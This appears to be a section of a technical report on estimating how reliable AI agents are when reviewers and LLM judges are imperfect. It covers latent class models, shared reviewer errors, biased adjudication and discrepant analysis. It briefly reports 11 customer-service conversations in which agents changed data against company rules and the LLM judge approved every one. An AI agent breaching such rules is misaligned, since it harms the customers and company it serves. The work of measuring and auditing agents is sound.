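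## Can true accuracy be estimated when no verdict is trusted?

Without a trusted expert, a team has to make an assumption about how its reviewers' mistakes are related. If reviewers err independently, the team can estimate both the agent's reliability and each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of verdicts, without knowing which actions were sound. The usual tool is a latent class model ("latent" means hidden). Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979, and researchers now apply it to labels from language models.

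### How the model works

The model assumes that each action belongs to one of two hidden classes, sound or faulty, and θ is the share that is sound. Each reviewer has their own correct acceptance rate s and false approval rate α. The model also assumes that, within each class, reviewers' verdicts are independent of one another.

The probability of any pattern of verdicts is then a sum of two products, one for each class. For example, the probability that reviewer 1 approves an action and reviewers 2 and 3 reject it is:

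θ s₁(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) + (1 − θ) α₁(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) gives the general formula for any number of medical tests. Multiplying these probabilities over every action in the log gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole log for given values of θ, s and α. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximize the likelihood.

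In a constructed example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 80% of them sound. Reviewer 1 has s = 0.95 and α = 0.30, reviewer 2 has 0.90 and 0.20, and reviewer 3 has 0.95 and 0.20, so their discrimination gaps are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. If they err independently, we expect these counts:

| Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Actions | Sound (hidden) | Faulty (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| approves | approves | approves | 6,522 | 6,498 | 24 |
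| approves | approves | rejects | 438 | 342 | 96 |
| approves | rejects | approves | 818 | 722 | 96 |
| approves | rejects | rejects | 422 | 38 | 384 |
| rejects | approves | approves | 398 | 342 | 56 |
| rejects | approves | rejects | 242 | 18 | 224 |
| rejects | rejects | approves | 262 | 38 | 224 |
| rejects | rejects | rejects | 898 | 2 | 896 |

The team sees only the "Actions" column. To recover the rest, Dawid and Skene's method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for language models:

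1. Treat the current estimates of θ and the error rates as correct, and calculate each action's probability of being sound from its verdicts.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate θ and the error rates. An action with a 90% chance of being sound counts as 0.9 of a sound action and 0.1 of a faulty one.

A simple way to start is to treat the majority vote as the truth. In the example, this gives a θ of 81.8% and an α of 23% for reviewer 1. That α is too low because the majority vote counts a fault as sound work whenever two reviewers miss it. The majority vote also treats the 398 actions that only reviewer 1 rejected as certainly sound, but step 1 lowers each one's chance of being sound to 93%. Step 2 then raises reviewer 1's α to 26% and lowers θ to 81.6%. Further rounds bring them to their true values of 30% and 80%.

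With real data, the method can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues therefore ran their models from 100 different starting points (*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, 2018).

### Why two reviewers are not enough

A log can't determine more unknowns than it has independent numbers. With k reviewers, 2^k patterns of verdicts are possible, and since their shares add up to one, only 2^k − 1 of those shares are independent. The model has 2k + 1 unknowns, namely θ and two error rates per reviewer.

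| Reviewers | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

If we remove reviewer 3 from the example, any reliability between about 63% and 90% fits the remaining verdicts exactly, even if we assume that the other two reviewers err independently and do better than chance. Logging more actions, even a million, would not narrow this range.

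Some researchers use the method with two verdicts anyway. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language models that classified code comments. The study started the procedure from 400 human labels and a prior expectation that the classifiers were accurate. The results depend on this extra information because it had to make up for the missing third verdict.

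Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough to estimate their error rates if researchers use them in two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three free frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two disease rates and two error rates for each test. For an agent, the two populations could be a project where 80% of its work is sound and another where 50% is.

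Hui and Walter's method works only if the error rates are the same in both populations. This is doubtful for human reviewers, because people seem to need less evidence to report a fault when faults are common. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 are more suspicious in the less reliable project, so that each s is 5 points lower and each α is 10 points lower. The method would then estimate the two reliabilities at 84% and 45%. It also requires the populations to differ in reliability, and the more they differ, the less likely reviewers are to behave the same way in both.

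### Solving the three-reviewer case by hand

With three reviewers, we can find θ without repeated fitting. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses this approach to prove that three conditionally independent judges are enough.

The calculation starts from covariances. The covariance of two reviewers' verdicts is the share of actions they both approve, minus the share they would both approve by chance. Reviewers 1 and 2 approve 82% and 76% of actions, so by chance they would both approve 62.3%. They actually both approve 69.6%, a covariance of 0.0728. If they err independently, their verdicts go together only because both respond to whether the action is sound, and the covariance is:

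c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)Δ₁Δ₂

The other two pairs have covariances of 0.078 (reviewers 1 and 3) and 0.084 (reviewers 2 and 3).

We also need the third central moment, T. Count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, subtract each reviewer's approval rate from their verdict, multiply the three results for each action, and take the average. In the example, T is −0.0328, and in general:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)Δ₁Δ₂Δ₃

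If we square T and divide by the product of the three covariances, the gaps cancel:

T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)] = 2.25

Because (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), the right-hand side is 1/[θ(1 − θ)] − 4. So 1/[θ(1 − θ)] is 6.25 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.16, which means θ is either 0.8 or 0.2.

Reviewer 1's error rates follow from the gap Δ₁, which is √(c₁₂c₁₃/[c₂₃ × 0.16]) = 0.65. With θ = 0.8, α₁ is the approval rate minus θΔ₁, or 0.82 − 0.52 = 0.30, and s₁ is α₁ + Δ₁, or 0.95.

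### Which class is the sound one?

We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether θ is 0.8 or 0.2, because swapping the names of the two classes leaves every frequency unchanged. In the swapped solution, only 20% of the work is sound, and reviewer 1 approves 30% of sound work and 95% of faulty work. To rule this out, we assume that reviewers approve sound work more often than faulty work. Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that assuming this about one reviewer is enough, since we can then determine from the data whether it holds for the others.

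The assumption can fail. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested seven language models with three prompts on two sets of questions, or 42 settings in all. In seven of these settings, the language model was no more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones, and the latent class model ranked the answers worse than chance. These seven settings all used the harder question set and a prompt without the reference answer.

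A small positive gap also makes T hard to distinguish from zero, because T depends on the product of all three gaps. Suppose three users review every command with the α of 0.864 that Anthropic measured, an assumed s of 0.98, and an approval rate of 97%. T would be about −0.0001. Even if the users erred independently, distinguishing T from zero with reasonable confidence would take more than 70,000 commands, each reviewed by all three. The method is therefore poorly suited to permission prompts, even though they produce plenty of verdicts.

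### How shared mistakes mislead the model

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 in the constructed example tend to miss the same faults. Reviewer 1 still approves 30% of faulty actions and reviewer 2 still approves 20%, but 13% now get approval from both, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors on faulty work is 0.38, about the average that Kohli found among nine language models.

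A model that assumes independence treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. It estimates θ at 83% instead of 80%, and α at 0.20 for reviewer 1 and 0.09 for reviewer 2, far below the true rates. Reviewer 3, the only one with independent errors, has the largest true gap (0.75) but the smallest estimated gap (0.73).

The fit gives no warning. Three reviewers supply exactly as many frequencies as there are unknowns, so the model reproduces the log perfectly. So does a model that allows reviewers 1 and 2 to overlap on faulty work, whatever overlap we assume between 0 and 13 points more than chance:

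| Assumed extra overlap | θ | α₁ | α₂ | s₃ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 83% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 7 points (the truth) | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 13 points | 75% | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

All three rows predict the same eight frequencies, yet the estimate of θ varies by 8 points across them and reviewer 1's α more than doubles. The log still rules out overlaps above 13 points, because they would require reviewer 3 to approve more than 100% of sound work.

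The errors can be much larger in real data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports how GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 classified 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts judged toxic. If we apply the three-verdict formula to the published frequencies, the estimated toxic share is only 51%, and GPT-4's estimated sensitivity is 97%, although it caught only 80% of the toxic responses. The estimates are wrong because all three models missed 14.2% of the toxic responses, whereas independent errors would have produced 4.5%. The formula treats most of these shared misses as harmless responses.

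These models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age. Chen and colleagues prove that if errors can be related in any way, the verdicts are consistent with every prevalence of toxic responses from 0% to 100%. The range stays the same even if we assume that toxic responses get at least as many positive verdicts as harmless ones, because the verdicts could still be unrelated to the truth.

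### Modelling the dependence

With four or more reviewers, analysts can use the spare frequencies to test for dependence or to model it. For example, Asselineau and colleagues analysed 623 stool samples from two French hospitals, each tested in five ways for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes stomach infections. The traditional reference is culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria. It misses some infections because campylobacter may not grow after too much exposure to air. The other four were a DNA test and three antigen tests.

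The researchers compared three models. One assumed independence, one allowed a shared influence on all five tests, and one allowed it on only the three antigen tests, which seemed plausible because those tests work in similar ways. All five tests were positive for 41 patients, and the models predicted 34, 42 and 40 respectively. All five were negative for 522 patients, and each model's prediction was within three of that number.

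Statistical tests rejected the first two models but not the third, although two pairs of diagnostic tests still showed some unexplained dependence. The third model estimated the sensitivity of culture at 82% (95% interval 70% to 90%) and the share of infected patients at 10.5%, compared with 9.0% by culture alone. It estimated sensitivity and specificity above 97% for two of the antigen tests. Scoring those tests against culture would have lowered both estimates.

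This result is fairly convincing because biologists already had independent reason to expect that culture would miss infections and rarely give false positives. The estimates also changed little when the researchers left out each antigen test in turn.

Choosing between dependence structures is usually harder. Only 17 of the 32 possible patterns occurred in the campylobacter data, and standard significance tests are unreliable when so many patterns are rare or absent. In simulations, significance tests that should have rejected a correct model 5% of the time did so between 0.2% and 11.6% of the time, so the researchers had to find the right thresholds by simulation. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that latent class estimates of diagnostic error may not be robust. Asselineau and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's recommendation to use at least ten diagnostic tests to distinguish between dependence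 structures, but few teams will have ten people review the same action.

### When many cases have no verdict

Teams often have several imperfect reviewers and leave most actions unreviewed. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems at once in a survey of tuberculosis in rural South Africa. The laboratory tested sputum (mucus from the lungs) from 4,942 of the 9,869 participants. Only people with symptoms or an abnormal chest X-ray were eligible for the two laboratory tests, and both tests can miss the disease.

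Keter and colleagues fitted a latent class model to symptoms, a radiologist's and a computer's readings of the X-ray, and the two laboratory tests. They allowed for dependence between results from the same X-ray and between results from the same sputum. They estimated the accuracy of the tests together with the missing laboratory results.

The estimated prevalence was 0.9% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.9%) assuming that testing depended only on recorded information, and 0.7% (0.5% to 1.1%) assuming that it could also depend on the disease itself. Counting everyone untested as healthy also gave 0.7%. The true prevalence was unknown, so the researchers checked the methods on simulated surveys. In these simulations, both versions of the full model corrected the two biases, but analysing only the people with laboratory results did not.

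In the simulations, counting untested people as healthy worked as long as the overall prevalence was below 3%. But the screening had missed very few cases, since only 0.1% of the simulated people who were ineligible for laboratory tests had tuberculosis. Rare faults alone therefore don't justify counting unreviewed actions as sound. In the constructed example of partial review, the automatic check missed almost a third of the faults.

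### Repeated verdicts from one language model

Language models make it easy to collect many verdicts, and some evaluators ask one model the same question several times. Zhang and Martinez tested whether a latent class model can estimate error rates from such repeated verdicts. They asked each of seven models ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer, collecting 52,500 verdicts. They then checked the verdicts against human labels.

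The repeated verdicts were very similar. On the easier of the two question sets, ten verdicts on an answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that tended to accept a wrong answer usually accepted it nearly every time.

The independence assumption therefore led the latent class model to overestimate the gap Δ in all 42 settings, typically by about 0.31, and its 95% intervals for α never contained the true value. Under this assumption, ten identical verdicts counted as evidence of accuracy, when they showed only that the language model was consistent.

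Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for how closely repeated verdicts on the same answer resemble each other. On the easier questions, the new intervals contained the true α in 90% of settings, but they were about 53 percentage points wide on average. Estimating the extra parameter takes at least five verdicts per answer, and even ten may not be enough when the verdicts are very similar. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 between repeated verdicts, the improved model still overestimated Δ by 0.10. Many of the real correlations were at least that high.

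How well the improved model worked depended mostly on the language model's true gap:

| True gap (Δ) | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 34 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 5 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 3 points |

So the method works best for judges that are already good, and a team needs some trusted labels to find out whether its judge is one of them.

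### Combining different language models

Using several models reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't eliminate it. Egami and Shin weaken the independence assumption so that it only has to hold among cases with similar recorded features, such as the length or difficulty of a text. If all models struggle with long texts, for example, accounting for length removes that source of shared error. They also suggest grouping closely related models, such as two versions of GPT. Models within a group can then share errors, as long as at least three groups err independently. Human annotators can form one group even if they are less accurate than the models, because their mistakes are likely to be different, but they must not see the models' labels.

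They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, using labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 to estimate how an accusation of wrongdoing against prefecture officials affected the chance that a complaint was reported upward. With expert labels, the estimated effect was −1.04 on the logistic regression scale. With labels from a single model, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. The combined method gave −0.84 without using any expert labels. When the researchers resampled the data 500 times, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for single models. The shortfall from 95% may be because two of the three labels came from closely related models.

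Another approach models the overlap directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote the same way. The terms can differ between the two classes, which allows for judges that overlap on faulty work but not on sound work. They tried this with six language models on three tasks:

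| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Overlap modelled separately in each class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The figures show how often the combined label was right, but not whether the method estimates θ or the judges' error rates correctly, which an evaluator of agents would need to know. The pairwise terms also require a large panel. With three judges there would be 13 unknowns but only 7 free frequencies, while with six there are 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies. Pairwise terms may also poorly describe a flaw that affects all the judges at once.

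*JABER* (2026) addresses the related problem of deciding whether an existing label needs correcting. It jointly estimates whether the label is right and whether the judges share a persistent bias, so their agreement doesn't automatically count as confirmation.

### Priors and assumed dependence

If the verdicts can't settle a question, the analyst needs outside information. Bayesian latent class models include it through priors, which describe how plausible each value of θ, s and α is before anyone looks at the verdicts. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that the priors may come from experts or earlier studies, while non-Bayesian versions use only the study's own data.

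When three accurate reviewers err independently, the influence of the priors fades as the log grows, but with only two reviewers it never does. In the constructed example, the verdicts limit θ to between 63% and 90%, and the priors determine which values in that range look most likely. The software will still report an estimate and an interval, but a reader who doesn't know the priors can't tell how much of the result came from the reviewers. A report of a Bayesian analysis should therefore state the priors and their sources, and show how the results change under other reasonable choices.

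Zhang and Martinez publish their priors, which are mostly weak. For instance, they treat every total error rate below 100% as equally plausible, but rule out judges that do worse than chance. This restriction is why their model failed in the seven settings where the gap was zero or negative.

Any assumption about dependence between verdicts should be stated just as openly. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends that an analyst choose a limit on how far the verdicts may depart from independence, then report every reliability consistent with that limit. In one simulated example, an agent's true reliability was 52.5% and the independence formula gave 50.2%. Allowing for all of the dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41% to 60%, and allowing for half of it gave 46% to 55%. The limit can't be estimated from the same verdicts, so it has to come from human labels or other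 outside evidence. The paper advises against ranking agents on the results without such evidence, and it recommends a random audit over this method whenever a team can run one.

Chen and colleagues avoid assumptions about dependence by using minimum accuracy rates from labelled data. The share of responses that are toxic can't exceed the share a model flags divided by the minimum share of toxic responses it catches. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses and caught 79.5% of the toxic ones, which gives an upper limit of 70.7%. A similar calculation from its specificity gives a lower limit of 49.7%. With an allowance for sampling error, the range from all three models is 46.8% to 74.4%.

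That range contains the true figure of 65%, but also the misleading 51% from the independence formula. If the log recorded only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, the range would be wider, from 34.8% to 73.1% even without the allowance for sampling error. This is because an accurate model's vote would count the same as an inaccurate one's. Review logs should therefore record who gave each verdict, even if the team only plans to count votes.

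### What does the hidden class mean?

A latent class model sorts actions into the two groups that best explain the verdicts, but the calculation does not ensure that those groups are sound and faulty work. Menten and Lesaffre emphasise that all the tests must correspond to the same underlying disease state. Asselineau and colleagues add that the hidden class may represent a related but different condition. They think the approach makes most sense for a clearly defined condition and tests with an established biological basis, and they consider infections a good case because the bacteria are either present or absent.

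An agent's work is rarely so clear-cut. Suppose an agent is 80% reliable and all the reviewers check only whether its code produces the right totals. A quarter of its faults are breaches of data rules, such as copying real customer orders to a test machine, and the reviewers treat these exactly like sound work. The model's "sound" class then includes the breaches, so its estimate of θ is 85% instead of 80%. If each reviewer approves 95% of sound work and 30% of all faulty work, the model's estimate of their false approval rate is about 8% instead of 30%.

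Adding more reviewers who follow the same convention wouldn't reveal the problem. The reviewers' errors are independent within each of the model's classes, so the model would fit the data perfectly and pass every statistical test. It would give a good estimate of how often the totals are right, but that estimate would be mislabeled as true accuracy.

Conventions can also make a careful reviewer look careless. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that 80 of an agent's 100 patches work and 50 of those also meet the project's standards. Two maintainers accept exactly those 50, while a tester accepts all 80. Each reviewer is correct by their own definition. But the model would classify only the 50 as sound, because that best fits the three sets of verdicts, and would estimate that the tester approves 60% of faulty patches. With two testers and one maintainer, it would estimate θ at 80% and that the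 maintainer rejects three in eight sound patches.

The remedy is to ask every reviewer the same specific questions, as Im did about task completion and company policy. A team with enough reviewers could fit a separate model to the answers to each question, and each hidden class would have a clearer meaning.

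## Does expert adjudication settle what is true?

Latent class models depend on assumptions about reviewers' errors because they have no verdict to treat as correct. Adjudication supplies one, but expert time is expensive, so teams rarely adjudicate everything. Their choice of cases can distort the results even if the experts never make a mistake.

### Forms of adjudication and what to hide

Adjudication commonly takes one of these forms:

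- A third reader decides the cases on which two reviewers disagree.
- A panel discusses each case until it reaches a consensus.
- Several experts vote separately, and the majority decides.
- A fixed rule combines several checks, for example "faulty if a test fails or the security reviewer objects". Medical researchers call this a composite reference standard.

In any form of adjudication, the adjudicators should not see the output they are helping to score, such as an automatic check's flag, because seeing it can bias their own verdict toward it. The other precautions depend on the form.

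A third reader who receives only disputed cases knows that somebody objected to each one, and may look harder for a fault. Mixing in some undisputed cases and hiding the earlier verdicts removes that clue. Experts who vote separately should never see each other's votes. Panel members can write down a verdict before they meet, so that the most senior person doesn't decide every case. Discussion helps when one member knows something the others don't, such as that a colleague still needs a certain branch. A vote would overrule that member, while a discussion might persuade the others.

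Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that a composite standard must leave out the check the team wants to score, to avoid incorporation bias. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) goes further. It advises experts to construct the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a sample. It also advises against using the new test's result to decide whether a patient gets an additional comparison test.

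The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the checks. Suppose, in a constructed example, that 85% of an agent's work is sound. Automated tests catch 70% of the faults and wrongly fail 2% of sound work, while a security reviewer catches 60% and wrongly rejects 5%. If they err independently, the two obvious rules give these results:

| Work counts as faulty if | Faults caught | Sound work passed | Measured reliability |
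|---|---:|---:|---:|
| either check objects | 88% | 93% | 81% |
| both checks object | 42% | 99.9% | 94% |

Neither rule gives the true figure of 85%. But if "sound" means that the code works and follows the security rules, and each check covers one of those requirements, then work that fails either check is faulty by definition. A composite standard is easier to defend in that case than when both checks are imperfect tests for the same fault.

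### Adjudicating only the rejections

The most tempting way to save expert time is to adjudicate only what reviewers rejected. This also tends to happen unplanned, because people appeal only when a reviewer or classifier blocks work they wanted.

In another constructed example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 150 are faulty:

| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers approve | 800 | 60 | 860 |
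| Reviewers reject | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Reviewers approve 860 of 1,000 outputs, or 86%, which is close to the true reliability of 85%. A panel that makes no mistakes then examines the 140 rejections and restores the 50 sound outputs among them. Adjudication therefore raises the reliability estimate to 910 in 1,000, or 91%, and increases the overestimate from 1 percentage point to 6.

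The panel made no mistakes, and it cut the number of wrong verdicts from 110 to 60. But the wrong rejections had been cancelling most of the wrong approvals, and the panel removed only the rejections. In the equation for the approval rate, this amounts to setting s to 1 and leaving the false approval rate α where it was:

adjudicated rate = θ + α(1 − θ) = 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.91

The estimate is too high whenever reviewers have approved anything faulty, and it is never too low. Adjudicating only the approvals would instead make it too low, at 80% in this case.

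The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the approvals as well. If the panel examines 200 of the 860, it should find about 14 faulty outputs, which implies about 60 among all the approvals. Subtracting those 60 from the 910 gives 850, the right answer. With that sample size, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 81% to 87%, so the audit has to be fairly large to be more useful than the raw approval rate was in this example. In practice, the team would not know that the raw rate happened to be close.

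A sample of approvals helps only as far as the panel can recognise the faults that reviewers missed. If the panel also missed half of those 60 faults, perhaps because it read the same misleading summary, the estimate would be 88%.

### Discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories have long used a similar shortcut, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, to evaluate new tests. They run the new test and an imperfect comparison test on every sample, apply a third test only where the first two disagree, and treat the corrected results as the truth. Laboratories commonly used this method to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia when Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, warned that it overstates both sensitivity and specificity, even if the third test is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also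 found that the bias usually favours the new test.

A worked example from the FDA shows how this happens. It has 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition:

| New test | Comparison test | Patients | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

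The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients, a true sensitivity of 86%. Its apparent sensitivity against the comparison test alone is 40/44, or 91%. A perfect third test then settles the nine disagreements between the two tests, and the laboratory assumes that the other 211 results are correct. Only 46 patients now seem to have the condition, and the new test detected 45 of them. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 98% and its apparent specificity to 100%.

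The six patients whom both tests missed now count as healthy. The third test is used only when the first two disagree, so even a perfect third test can't find them. Agreement between the new test and the reference can only rise, because the procedure only turns disagreements into agreements. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would raise agreement. With nine disagreements, it would rise from 96% to about 98%.

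The new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, so it was right more often than the comparison test in this group. But the FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. An unbiased estimate requires a third test that qualifies as a reference standard, applied to at least some of the cases where the first two agreed. The FDA therefore suggests applying the third test to every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then weighting the results. The sample can't be too small. Both tests were wrong in six of the 171 cases they both called negative, so a random sample of 30 of those cases would include only about one of the errors.

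Umemneku Chikere and colleagues are more cautious about designs that add a sample of agreements, and say researchers still need to establish whether these designs remove enough of the bias. They should if the third test is perfect and the random sample is properly weighted, but real third tests are rarely perfect.

Some studies still use this practice despite the criticism. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results improved to 95.3% after researchers retested disagreements, although 34 of the 62 disagreements remained unresolved. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* defines the reference result for respiratory viruses as the majority of three methods, including the new test itself. Researchers used the third method only when the other two disagreed.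 By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes the investigation of each disagreement but leaves the original accuracy figures unchanged, so readers get the extra information without the bias.

The third test also has to be independent of the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* covers four studies that used DNA amplification to settle disagreements between older laboratory methods and a new panel that was itself based on DNA amplification. When only the panel was positive, the third test generally agreed with it, as expected of a similar method. When only the older methods were positive, the third test more often agreed with the older methods, so the similarity didn't always help the panel. A team also lacks an independent test if it settles disputes between reviewers and an agent by asking a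 model from the agent's family.

### Two expert standards for the same X-rays

Adjudicating every case avoids the selection problem, but the result still depends on the experts. Baltay and colleagues scored the same decisions against two expert standards and reached different conclusions about whether AI assistance had helped.

The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students, none with medical training, to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this once with an AI classifier and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. The X-rays came from a public repository where each knee has a grade from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe). Half were labeled grade 0 and half grade 2 or higher. The researchers left out grade 1, which is considered too uncertain to count as healthy or diseased.

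The classifier was trained on other images from the same repository. The researchers deliberately chose images on which it was wrong 15 times out of 50, so that students would have some mistakes to catch. In the assisted session, students first recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's prediction, its confidence and a heat map, and gave a final answer.

Accuracy measured against the repository's labels rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002).

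The second standard came from a radiologist and two radiology residents. They graded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. The researchers added ten images that were likely to be grade 1, so that the three readers would not expect every knee to be clearly healthy or clearly diseased. A case was settled if all three grades fell on the same side of the boundary. The readers discussed the remaining cases at a meeting led by another resident.

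The panel put 23 of the 50 images in grade 1, the indeterminate grade. It agreed with only 6 of the repository's 25 healthy labels, moving 14 to grade 1 and 5 to grade 2 or above. Of the 25 arthritis labels, it kept 16 and moved 9 to grade 1. Without the indeterminate images, students' accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, but the gain was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

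Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the students were better than the first scoring suggested. AI may still have helped them. Two other tests, one comparing students' answers just before and just after they saw the prediction, found a small, barely significant gain.

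The gain lost significance mainly because the analysis left out the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify, rather than because it corrected bad labels. On the remaining 27 images, the gain wasn't significant by the repository's labels either (p = 0.087). Most of the original gain came from the 23 excluded images, where seeing the prediction changed 116 wrong answers to right and 26 right answers to wrong, by the repository's labels. The classifier had learned the repository's conventions, and its predictions moved students towards them where the X-rays were least clear. An agent trained on a company's past approvals could look helpful for the same reason if the company also scored it against such approvals.

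The panel may not be closer to the truth than the repository. Its members' independent grades had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 when simplified to two classes, although 84% of the grades were within one step of each other. The panel also graded the knees as somewhat worse on average than the repository did, so the two groups may simply have used different thresholds. Because the meeting had no fixed rule for settling disagreements, images with identical independent grades sometimes received different final grades. Baltay and colleagues therefore call their standard "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". Their evidence shows that the conclusion about AI assistance was unstable, but it doesn't establish which version was right.

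### A human reference for agents' conversations

Im faced similar difficulties with the 120 customer-service conversations described at the start of this report, a stratified sample of the 2,160 that agents had conducted in the benchmark tau2-bench. The two annotators judged every conversation independently, without seeing which model the agent used, any automatic evaluator's decision, or the benchmark's own answer. Some long tool results had been cut short in the material, and Im corrected this before the annotators started. Otherwise both might have missed the same facts, and their agreement would have hidden the problem.

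Separate questions made it possible to see where the annotators disagreed:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa | Final "yes" labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 | 68 of 120 |
| Did it follow company policy? (first round) | 65% | 0.32 | – |
| Did it follow company policy? (second round) | 74% | 0.31 | 83 of 120 |
| Was it right to change the data or leave it alone? | 75% | 0.48 | 67 of 120 |

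As planned, the annotators met once after the first round to discuss the policy question. They agreed to count a conversation as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Both then independently judged policy compliance again.

Agreement rose by 9 points, but kappa didn't improve. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The meeting had also changed the question, so policy labels from the two rounds are not comparable. An agent that broke a rule and then repaired the damage might have failed under the original wording.

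The annotators still disagreed about at least one question in 62 conversations, which left 80 of the 360 labels in dispute. The same two people went back to the evidence, settled these labels together and wrote down a reason for each decision. They could leave a label unresolved but never did. During the meeting, they also had to add a rule that if a customer had fully confirmed a change and then ended the conversation, the agent should still have made the change. This rule affected seven conversations.

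Adjudicating only the disputed labels resembles discrepant analysis, but these disputes were between two people who had not seen the automatic evaluators' verdicts, so resolving them did not automatically favour any evaluator. The method still has the other weakness of discrepant analysis, because nobody re-examined the 280 labels on which the annotators agreed. The annotators worked for the same company, and one of them, Im, had designed the study. Blinding does not prevent two colleagues from misreading a policy in the same way.

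Im repeated the comparison of evaluators without the 80 adjudicated labels. The results hardly changed on the questions about the task and the data. For example, a simple rule-based check beat a language-model judge on the task question by 18.2 points with all the labels and by 18.6 points without the adjudicated ones. The order of the evaluators changed on the policy question, so Im declines to rank them there. Any team can run this test with little effort, but it can't reveal mistakes that both annotators made.

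The labels also show how much an agent's measured reliability depends on what is being judged. Weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, they imply that the agents handled 57% of requests correctly, followed policy in 69% of conversations and made the right decision about the data in 56%. (The agents used GPT-4.1 models, which are well behind current ones.) A single verdict of "approved" would have hidden these differences and might also have hidden serious failures. The annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent changed data against the rules, and the study's main language-model judge passed all 11.

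### When there is no single right answer

The FDA defines a reference standard as one that divides patients into two groups, those with the condition and those without. The radiologists put almost half of the knees in neither group. Much of an agent's work could be just as hard to classify. For example, a support ticket might fit both "billing" and "technical fault".

Before accepting that a case has no answer, a team should find out why the experts can't settle it. If they lack evidence, running the code on real invoices may be more useful than another opinion. If the criterion is vague, a more precise one may help them agree, though the team should report the change. Some disagreements will remain even then. Two experienced maintainers can fully understand a patch and still disagree about whether a quick repair is acceptable the day before a release.

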